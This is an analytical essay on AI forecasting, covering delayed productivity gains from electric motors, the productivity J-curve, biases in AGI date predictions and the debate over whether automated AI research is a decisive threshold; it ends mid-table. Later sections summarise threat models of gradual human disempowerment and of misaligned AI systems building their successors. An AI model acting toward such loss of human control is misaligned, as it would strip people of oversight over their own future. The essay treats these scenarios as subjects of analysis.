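Electric motors' share of factory power more than doubled between 1909 and 1919, yet output per hour grew no faster than before. It grew much faster in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since 1879, also rose by 52% that decade.

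According to David, factories had to change their layout before they could gain much from motors. In a nineteenth-century factory, a water wheel or steam engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order the work required.

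Manufacturers first used electric motors in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines, so one motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Finally, factories put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts, but this became common only in the 1920s. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, change one department without stopping the others, and use lighter, single-story buildings, since the walls no longer had to support the shafting.

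Owners waited because their old factories still worked, and scrapping them would have lost money. Electricity from large regional power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Most architects and engineers did not know how to design the new kind of factory and had to learn by building many of them in different industries.

Electricity wasn't the only cause of faster productivity growth in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more out of each worker just as the new factories made this easier. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a general cause, but that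 cause could be expensive labor as well as electric power.

A country could adopt electric motors quickly and still gain much less from them than America did. Britain built its national grid later, and its factories then caught up with American ones in using motors by the end of the 1930s, because they could copy a finished technology. But British manufacturing productivity, adjusted for both labor and capital, grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with more than 5% in America in the 1920s. David and Wright think American high schools were part of the reason, because they supplied workers who could easily learn new routines.

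David and Wright also warn against using the history to forecast. It can justify patience with a technology that hasn't yet raised productivity, but it can't show that the technology eventually will.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing a business is an investment, but company accounts and national statistics rarely record it as one. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that this distorts measured productivity whenever a new technology requires a lot of reorganization. While employees reorganize the business, they produce less for sale, so productivity appears to fall. Later the business produces more with the same recorded staff and equipment, so productivity appears to grow faster than it does. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

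A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and ten of the workers spend two years doing nothing but reorganizing the firm's work around it. Each year of their reorganizing is worth $1 million and adds $150,000 to annual output from the next year on.

| Year | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Measured growth | Growth if reorganizing counts as output |
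|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 million | $100,000 | | |
| 1 | $9.00 million | $90,000 | −10.0% | 0% |
| 2 | $9.15 million | $91,500 | +1.7% | +1.5% |
| 3 | $10.30 million | $103,000 | +12.6% | +1.5% |

The firm improved by about 3% in all, and that gain resulted from two years of unrecorded work. Someone who judged the AI system in year 2 would call it a failure, since measured output per worker was still 8.5% below where it started, but would see a boom a year later.

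For a whole economy, the size of the error depends on three things:

understatement of productivity growth = *h* × *s* × (*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>)

Here *h* is hidden investment per dollar of recorded investment, *s* is recorded investment as a share of output, and *g*<sub>I</sub> and *g*<sub>K</sub> are the growth rates of investment and of the capital stock. Suppose companies spend 2% of output on AI and make another $2 of hidden investment for every dollar recorded. If investment grows by 40% a year and the capital stock by 20%, official figures understate productivity growth by 2 × 0.02 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 0.8 percentage points. Once investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, they overstate it.

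Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate *h* from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect assets that the accounts leave out. After adjusting for the hidden investment that went with computers and software, they estimate that American productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The estimate may be too high, because share prices can also reflect monopoly profits or overoptimism.

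In a 2018 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked whether AI already explained the slow growth at the time. For the answer to be yes in 2017, each recorded dollar of AI investment would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to go with it. They thought this was plausible for that year but not for earlier years, when companies had spent far less on AI.

In this theory, the dip in productivity looks the same whether firms are building something valuable or wasting their employees' time. Only a later rise can distinguish the two, so weak productivity figures during the dip are poor evidence for or against AI.

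### What the economic figures show

Software is one of the first places to look for a rise in output from AI, because programmers adopted it early and need no new equipment to use it. Even there, faster coding may not lead to many more finished programs.

Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part three times as fast while testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before. Each release then takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 73%, of the original time, so a team can ship about 36% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could ship only two-thirds more releases unless it also sped up the other steps.

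Sarma and colleagues reviewed the evidence in early 2026 and found that AI's effects on particular tasks had not appeared in economy-wide statistics. They cite Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which found minimal effects in Denmark through early 2024. AI systems could then complete only short tasks, so the Danish result is weak evidence about the effects of today's systems.

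Investment is much easier to see. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025).

The figure doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without AI, because it covers all kinds of computers and software. Furman also noted that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that investment in AI and other information technology gave an outsized boost to demand in the first three quarters of 2025.

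Investment figures like these measure what companies spend on computers and software, not what they gain from using them. A new data center adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody ever rents its computers.

### Why AI may spread faster than motors did

Chatbots have spread much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, as Sarma and colleagues note, because people could use it on phones and computers they already owned. Businesses are also paying for AI, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than superforecasters expected.

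Skeptics of rapid change, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, think the number of users is the wrong measure. An employee who uses a chatbot to write the same reports as before is like a factory owner who bought an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Revenue from AI is somewhat better evidence, since companies rarely keep spending more on a tool they find useless, but it doesn't show that they have reorganized their work.

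Sarma and colleagues also describe an argument that the history of motors may not apply to AI. Motors could not redesign factories, but a sufficiently capable AI system could study how a company works, write the software to connect itself to the company's records, and learn the job from the people doing it. Companies that fear losing to competitors would have a strong reason to let it do this.

This seems right for some steps and doubtful for others. Suppose a technology takes ten years to reach wide use: four for integration and reorganization, three for official approval and three for building equipment. If AI makes the first part four times as fast, the total falls only to seven years. AI could help with approval and construction too, but some waiting is unavoidable. Researchers in the Swedish mammogram trial had to follow the women for two years to count the cancers that appeared between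 screenings, and faster analysis would not have shortened those two years.

New companies could make a bigger difference. David blamed much of the delay in electrification on old factories that were still worth running. A company founded around AI has no old way of working to protect. If such companies take customers from established ones, an industry can change without the established ones reorganizing. This is easiest in industries like software, which need few permits, and much harder in medicine, where a new company needs the same licenses as an old one.

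If AI speeds its own adoption, the effect should appear first in software. Once AI also takes over testing and review, releases should grow nearly as fast as the amount of code. If releases kept growing much more slowly than code while the models improved, the cause would probably be people's decisions or a lack of demand for more software.

### How much of each delay this explains

Slow deployment can excuse a missed date only if the system was ready by then. One test is whether the prediction would have come true if every obstacle to deployment had disappeared on the predicted date.

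Hinton's prediction about radiologists would have come much closer to being right if use had kept pace with capability. Payment rules, liability and the law on unsupervised software explain much of why hospitals still employ a radiologist to read every scan, and radiologists' other duties explain more. But the available programs are also too narrow, and too unreliable at unfamiliar hospitals, to do the whole job, so many radiologists would have stayed employed under any rules.

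The causes of delay for driverless cars have changed over time. Sergey Brin's prediction of 2017 failed because nobody had a car that could drive safely without supervision, so regulatory approval would not have helped. Since Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, much of the delay elsewhere has come from mapping cities, buying cars and getting permits, although the software also had to improve for freeways and snow. Slow deployment explains little of Tesla's delay in America, because the company now admits that millions of the cars it sold can't drive unsupervised.

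In speech recognition, by contrast, use mostly came before the predicted capability. Siri came out five years before Microsoft announced human parity. Slow adoption can't explain why recognition isn't perfect, but it may explain why Gates was wrong to expect more searches by voice than by typing, since people can prefer a keyboard even when voice input works.

Cautious hospitals and slow regulators don't excuse a missed AGI date if the forecast was only about capability. The researchers who gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence were forecasting when it would be feasible, not when people would adopt it. Slow adoption could delay AGI indirectly, by leaving AI companies with less revenue to spend on training better models, but the forecast would still be wrong.

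## How forecasters choose dates, and the errors this produces

When neither rare failures nor slow adoption explains a missed date, the forecaster may have chosen the date badly. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people choose such dates, mostly for projects much smaller than AGI.

### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department, Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take, even after missing many earlier deadlines. They attributed it to an "internal approach," in which planners think through the steps of the current project and ignore how long similar ones took. They recommended starting with how long such projects usually take.

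In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea on 37 Canadian psychology students who had nearly finished their theses. Each student gave three estimates of when they would hand in their thesis.

| Estimate | Average prediction | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 34 days | 30% |
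| If everything went as badly as possible | 49 days | 49% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Their guesses were informative, since students who predicted longer times usually took longer.

In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to do a computer exercise that took about an hour. Those who simply predicted when they would finish were 1.3 days too optimistic on average. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished earlier assignments, and was still a day too optimistic. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen. This almost eliminated the average bias, because some students became too pessimistic and offset those who were still too optimistic. The typical prediction was still wrong by about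 1.9 days, no better than in the other groups.

Buehler and colleagues then asked other students to predict when members of the first group would finish. These observers made the opposite error, guessing 1.7 days too late. AI forecasts show a similar pattern. Company leaders have tended to predict dates that were too early for their own products, while superforecasters, who watch from outside, have predicted dates that were too late. But an hour-long student exercise is weak evidence about AGI, and company leaders and superforecasters differ in many other ways.

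The outside approach works best with a large set of comparable projects. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his co-authors compared predicted and actual costs across many projects. A planner can then adjust a new estimate for the usual overrun. Applying Tesla's past slip ratio to its latest date is a crude version of this.

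It is unclear which past forecasts should be used to adjust a predicted date for AGI. Using the promises of the 1950s and 1960s will add decades to the date, while using forecasts of test scores since 2021 will move it closer. Kahneman and Tversky recognized this difficulty, and gave the date of an effective cure for leukemia as an example of a question with almost no similar cases.

### The arithmetic of parts

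Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that a builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. The same is true of a milestone that depends on several advances. Suppose AGI needs five independent advances, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The chance that all five arrive by then is

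0.5<sup>5</sup> = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

For an even chance of having all five parts, each must be 0.5<sup>1/5</sup>, or 87%, likely. The median date for AGI is therefore the date by which each part is 87% likely, which could be many years after each part's median date. Planners who know this often add extra time, but Kahneman and Tversky found that they rarely add enough, because they start from the original date and adjust it too little.

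Multiplying probabilities can also produce dates that are much too late. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, listed the steps needed for AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They gave the steps chances between 16% and 95%, which multiply to 0.4%. They estimated each chance assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, so the steps didn't need to be independent. This is the right procedure, but it is hard to carry out, because the forecaster has to imagine a world with much better AI than today's and may not raise the later chances enough. Small errors then compound, so that raising the chance of each of ten steps from 60% to 80% raises the total from 0.6% to 11%.

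Forecasters who list the steps to a goal also assume that they know how it will be reached. If any *one* of the five advances in the first example were enough for AGI, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would be 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 97% instead of 3%. Dreyfus was wrong about chess because he insisted on a step that Deep Blue didn't need.

### Is AGI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this claim in *How We're Predicting AI*, using predictions that two researchers had collected by searching the literature since 1950. Of the 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range.

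Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert ones, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Of the other 33 predictions, 13 (39%) did the same. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also described a popular explanation for the cluster of dates about 20 years away, which is that such a date makes the predictor's work seem relevant but won't be proved wrong during the predictor's career. They found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

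AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the comparison with experts was based on a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column as "expert", but it recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the options. Kurzweil, Brooks and I. J. Good therefore each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the doubtful Minsky quotation, was on the expert side. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026 without mentioning that it had been corrected.

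AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, and added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. It sorted the predictors by occupation, and Armstrong recalculated how far ahead their predicted dates were.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
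| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Predictions differed by occupation, though some of the groups are very small. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years away in every group except "others." AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls the evidence for a cluster around 20 years weak, and finds little sign that a bias caused it.

The cluster might also have an innocent cause. The median predicted date in the collection was 2030, and most of the predictions were made within a period of about 20 years. If many people around 2010 expected AI in about 2030, their predictions would cluster 20 years ahead. To tell whether forecasters keep to a fixed year or a fixed distance ahead, one has to compare the same people's predictions over time, as the slip ratio does.

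### Optimists and people with something to sell

Optimists may dominate public predictions even if every forecaster is honest. People who expect AI soon are more likely to make it their career, and those who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AGI. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date among predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known something the others didn't, so AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias from selection.

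Optimists also have more reason to publish. Somebody who expects AGI in ten years is probably more likely to write a book about it than somebody who expects it in a hundred. People who collect predictions can add to this bias. According to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, the original collection included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Comparing public statements with surveys of similar people gives a rough measure of the effect, which AI Impacts puts at less than a decade. Early predictions are also consistent with this bias. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds that public predictions from before 1980 look optimistic, but answers to a larger early survey don't.

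Surveys could have the same problem if skeptics refuse to answer. One conference speaker refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it a "biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied and pressed them to answer. Only three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than their group's average. Three replies are too few to settle whether the missing people were skeptics, but they don't support the idea. Grace and colleagues found that most groups answered their much larger survey at similar rates.

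Incentives can also change the dates people announce without changing what they believe. A founder who needs investors gains from an early date, and Tesla was selling its software in advance. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a suspicion from *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims are made "with at least one eye on marketing," but this doesn't measure how much incentives affect predictions.

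Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the median expert on its panel expected significantly less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies did, but the panel's industry professionals did not differ systematically from its economists, computer scientists or policy specialists. If self-interest explains the gap between leaders and the panel, it seems to affect people who speak for a company more than those who only work in the industry. Leaders' greater knowledge probably explains part of the gap, since they see models before anyone else and their recent forecasts were only slightly too early, while the panel's were too late.

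The clearest example of incentives distorting the public record is the pessimistic 1997 survey that speech recognition researchers withheld to protect their funding. Without anyone having to lie, the record came to overstate the field's optimism.

Critics can also gain from extreme dates, since a firm "never" attracts more attention than "probably in 30 years." AI Impacts expects people with unusual views to state them more often, whether their dates are very early or very late. It doesn't estimate how much this affects critics' dates. An early date isn't proof of dishonesty. The thesis students had no investors, and Kahneman and Tversky noted that people underestimate how long work will take even when they are penalized for it.

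### Moving definitions

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. This habit of deciding that a task doesn't require intelligence once a machine can do it is called the AI effect. It can make a correct forecast look like a failure, because critics judge the forecast by a standard they adopted after the machine succeeded.

The word "AI" is now used more loosely. Armstrong and Sotala use it in the old-fashioned sense of a machine with abilities comparable to a person's, and note that "AGI" would now be clearer. A prediction of "AI by 2000" was wrong in that older sense but easily right by today's usage.

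A company can loosen a target until its product meets it. Tesla's promise narrowed from "complete autonomy" to driving in limited zones, and OpenAI welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" while its president called AGI fuzzy. A narrower promise may also be an honest correction, if the company admits that it missed the original one.

Forecasters sometimes define the same milestone differently from the start. When Alexander Kruel asked researchers about machines "roughly as good as humans," Pei Wang took this to mean machines that process information by roughly the same principles as people, while Nils Nilsson took it to mean machines that can do about 80% of human jobs. In a survey with no space for comments, their dates would have looked like answers to the same question.

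Uneven abilities allow both kinds of redefinition. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system could beat people in 80% of domains and be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Written criteria prevent most such redefinition, but they can be too rigid, like the Metaculus rules under which the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may never count.

### Missing feedback

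Forecasters learn from their errors when they find out about them. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. They make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon see the result.

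Nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI. Sarma and colleagues add that skill at precise, short-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain score by next year, may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. There is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for predicting when AGI will arrive.

The little feedback that exists is also one-sided, because until AGI arrives, a predicted date can be proven wrong only by being too early. All 15 failed dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were too early, but that would be true even if forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction.

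Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, and this became an industry plan. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy," because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace. Early AGI dates may also attract money and people that bring AGI closer. Pessimistic judgments can have the opposite effect. The ALPAC and Lighthill reports helped to end funding for research that might have proved them too pessimistic. An alarming early date might also delay AGI if it persuades governments to slow development.

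### Why some dates were too late

The planning fallacy and the tendency of optimists to enter the field make predicted dates too early, so they can't explain why the Olympiad gold medal and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came so much earlier than most forecasters expected. The other errors can make dates too early or too late. A forecaster can forget a necessary step or insist on an unnecessary one, definitions can become stricter or looser, very early and very late predictions both attract attention, and the actual date can fall on either side of a range that is too narrow.

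The remedy for the planning fallacy can itself make dates too late. Kahneman and Tversky recommend moving an intuitive estimate toward the average for similar cases, and moving it further when the outcome is hard to predict. If an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000, and the correlation between such predictions and actual sales is 0.6, the corrected estimate is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

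They concede that this method will very rarely predict an exceptional outcome. They accept this because a forecaster who tries to pick out the exceptions will also wrongly pick many ordinary cases.

Mathematics in 2026 was exceptional, with roughly 90 times as many problems solved as the historical rate implied. A careful forecaster who used that rate would have been much further off than an enthusiast who ignored it. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight. They thought it was much harder to predict when such problems would be solved than when work that needs only money and effort would be finished. They recommended much wider date ranges for problems that need insight, and a wide enough range would have included 2026.

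## Whether single milestones matter more than steady gains

A range of dates wide enough to include the right one gives a planner little to act on. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even an exact date for AGI would be of little use, because AI changes the world through many small improvements that people adopt gradually. The AI Futures Project thinks AI becoming able to do AI research matters more than any other milestone, because every later one will then arrive sooner.

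### The case for steady gains

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they call electricity and the internet normal technologies too. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. Their follow-up essay, AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, applies this view to predicted dates. The argument runs roughly like this:

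1. No test or event divides AI systems into those before AGI and those after it.
2. AI changes the economy and the balance of power between countries only as people put it to use, which takes decades.
3. The damage an AI system can do depends on what people let it control as well as on its abilities.
4. So the date when some system first counts as AGI tells businesses and governments little about what to do.

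The essay contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal once a bomb exploded, and the bomb soon helped to end a war. Narayanan and Kapoor think the arrival of AGI will not be obvious and its effects will not be immediate. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work," but whether a system meets that definition depends on the world as much as on the system. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on test scores avoid this dependence, but a system can meet them and still be of little use at work. Even skill at chess is ambiguous, since a chatbot that plays badly can download a chess program and beat anyone.

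These examples show that AGI has no precise date, but an approximate one can still be worth knowing. Nobody can name the day when electric motors took over American factories. A manufacturer in 1909 would still have gained a great deal from knowing that the change would happen in the 1920s.

The premise that effects come slowly has more historical support. Growth averaged less than 3% a year during the Industrial Revolution, but it transformed the world because it continued for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the country that builds AGI first to gain a lasting advantage, because hundreds of thousands of specialists work on AI and their knowledge spreads quickly. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and thought that how widely each country used AI would matter more than this gap.

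However, a lag matters more when progress is faster. If progress became ten times as fast, a company six months behind would lack improvements that used to take five years. The argument about countries therefore depends on the assumption that no such acceleration is coming, which the AI Futures Project disputes.

The premise about control depends on distinguishing capability from power. Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and powers that somebody has to grant, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can withhold such powers from a system however capable it becomes. They expect companies to have good business reasons to keep AI under supervision, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

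### Drivers and companions

AI has already affected some people's work and friendships without reaching any of the famous milestones. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which uses figures from Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings.

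Waymo may not be the main cause of the decline in drivers' trips. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported in January that drivers in five cities with driverless taxis were making 5.32% fewer trips per hour. The decline was nearly 10% in Los Angeles, but drivers nationwide were also making 2.56% fewer trips. In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, only 5% of people in Los Angeles had used a driverless ride service in the past year, while about 28% had used one with a driver. Tourists use taxis too, but so small a service is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

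San Francisco's drivers have done better, although Waymo competes with them too. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that they earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier. The median price of a ride stayed at $16.95, but the ride-hailing platforms' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. As a share of the fare, the fee fell by 46% in San Francisco and 3% in Los Angeles, but rose by 7% nationwide. Uber and Lyft may have taken less in San Francisco to keep drivers from leaving. Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of driverless cars from other changes in each market.

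If Waymo did cause these changes, they support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a technology's effects depend on what companies decide to do with it. The same cars may have left drivers worse off in one city and better off in another. But the drivers' case also shows why a threshold can matter. However well a car drives, it takes no work from taxi drivers if someone still has to sit in it to supervise. Waymo's software improved gradually for years, but its cars began to compete with drivers only when the company could remove the supervisor.

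AI companions did not have to cross a comparable threshold to gain users. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (November 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them said they had an AI companion, although no machine has yet passed the two-hour Turing test that Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on. A companion has to be pleasant to talk to and always available, and its user usually knows it is a machine.

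A forecaster waiting for AGI would have missed young people starting to use AI companions. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one had an AI companion, roughly four in five of those with an AI companion would also have a close human friend. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but we can't tell from a single survey whether the AI made them lonely or lonely people sought it out.

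### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may improve and spread in small steps that could still end with people permanently losing control of their future. They disagree with a common view among people who expect steady gains, that gradual change is reassuring because it leaves time to adapt.

The argument starts from the reasons governments and economies serve people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them.

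This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. A company that lets a cheap and competent AI make its purchasing decisions may do better than one that doesn't, so its competitors follow. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another. People who earn little from their work have less money to spend on politics, and may fail to get laws passed that would have protected their incomes.

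This seriously challenges the idea that people can simply choose not to give AI power. Each company or ministry makes its own choice under competitive pressure, and nobody decides how much influence to hand over in total.

The weakest part of the argument is the link between work and influence. Retired people in most democracies do little paid work but have considerable political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensions still depend on taxes from other people's work, and that no society has yet tried to keep its institutions loyal to a population it doesn't need. That is true, but it also means there is little historical evidence either way.

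*Gradual Disempowerment* also has no milestone that could slip. A critic has to test it against quantities that change slowly, such as the share of government revenue from wage taxes or the share of important decisions that a person could realistically overrule.

### When AI does the research

The argument for a decisive threshold is older than most of the forecasts. I. J. Good, the mathematician whose own predicted date slipped by 16 years, stated it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and called it "the last invention that man need ever make." The reasoning has four steps:

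1. Designing AI systems is intellectual work.
2. AI will eventually do this work better than people.
3. Better AI systems will then design still better ones, and do it faster.
4. So the arrival of an AI that can replace its designers will change the speed of everything that follows.

The AI Futures Project's version requires less than Good's, because an AI that excels at AI research could start the process even if it remained poor at law or plumbing. The group therefore forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher separately from AGI. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence follows within about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

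If they are right, the date is very useful. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and conclude that companies should pause or substantially slow their most advanced work now, ideally under an international agreement. They think companies aren't on track to make such a system share their goals, and that it would be dangerous to put a system with the wrong goals in charge of building its successors. They also expect that China could steal its training method. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that knowledge spreads, but they think this makes a lead in AI short-lived and is therefore a reason to worry less about who gets there first.

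AI's share of AI research can grow smoothly while most of the acceleration comes at the very end, when the last people stop being needed. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast, which is twice as fast at a share of 50%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. This weakens one reply to the threshold argument, that there will be no moment when the process begins because AI already does part of the research and its share is growing continuously.

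A much better reply is that experiments are a bottleneck, since even a brilliant researcher has to wait for them. In the square-root rule, Cotra assumed that extra labor can partly replace experiments. But half the time needed for each advance might, for example, go on experiments that AI can't shorten.

| Researchers' labor speeds up by | Progress, if labor can partly replace experiments | Progress, if half the time is fixed |
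|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | Just under 2 times |

With fixed experiments, even a perfect AI researcher would at most double the pace. That ceiling already looks too low if Cotra is right about how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, but a ceiling of five or ten times would still fit the evidence. A tenfold acceleration that then leveled off would be an enormous change, but not the explosion Good described.

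Narayanan and Kapoor mention other bottlenecks in the AI Snake Oil essay. Some abilities may require data that can only come from interacting with people and the physical world. Researchers also concentrate on popular ideas and neglect the ones that would lead to breakthroughs, and AI might make this worse.

But the essay concedes that AI could improve itself without such limits, which might cause sudden changes, so it calls for early warning systems. It argues that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, because a system could meet them and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting them. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how likely such a threshold is and how much it would change outside the laboratory, and less about whether one could exist.

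### Rules that need a trigger

Even if AI's abilities grow smoothly, a contract or law often has to specify when something changes. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to use AGI for this in their 2019 agreement, which let OpenAI's board declare on its own that the company had achieved AGI. That would have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology. According to the blogger natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*, the companies replaced this clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. No one can dispute whether a date has passed, but the date doesn't depend on what AI can do.

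A legal threshold can be useful even if nothing special happens at that point, as with a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Companies can measure that number and know in advance whether they will exceed it. But training methods improve, so each year a company can build a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

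Thresholds based on what AI can do are more directly related to the danger but harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make planners revise any assumption that AGI is far away: an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They think safety measures should respond to new capabilities, while help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs. Automated research is hard to measure because AI companies hold most of the evidence, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to share it for fear of competitors and regulators.

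In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give people time to test the model before it influences its successors. The proposal makes most sense if AI's role in research is unusually important, as supporters of the threshold argument believe. But the law would apply to every large step, so nobody would have to identify the day when AGI arrived.

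A wait of 60 to 90 days looks short next to recent progress. If time horizons double every 4.3 months, they grow by about 40% to 60% in that time. Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger," and companies could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements. A rule that counted the total gain since the last review would be harder to avoid.

Driverless cars show that the most useful trigger may be a transfer of responsibility. After a crash, a court needs to know whether a person was supposed to be watching, and the SAE levels specify this. Rules for AI agents could similarly depend on whether a person has to approve an action before the agent takes it.

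### What each side expects to see

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they think it is hard to find middle ground between their view and AI 2027. The two views lead to different predictions, some of which people could check within a few years.

| What to watch | If automated research is a decisive threshold | If gains stay steady |
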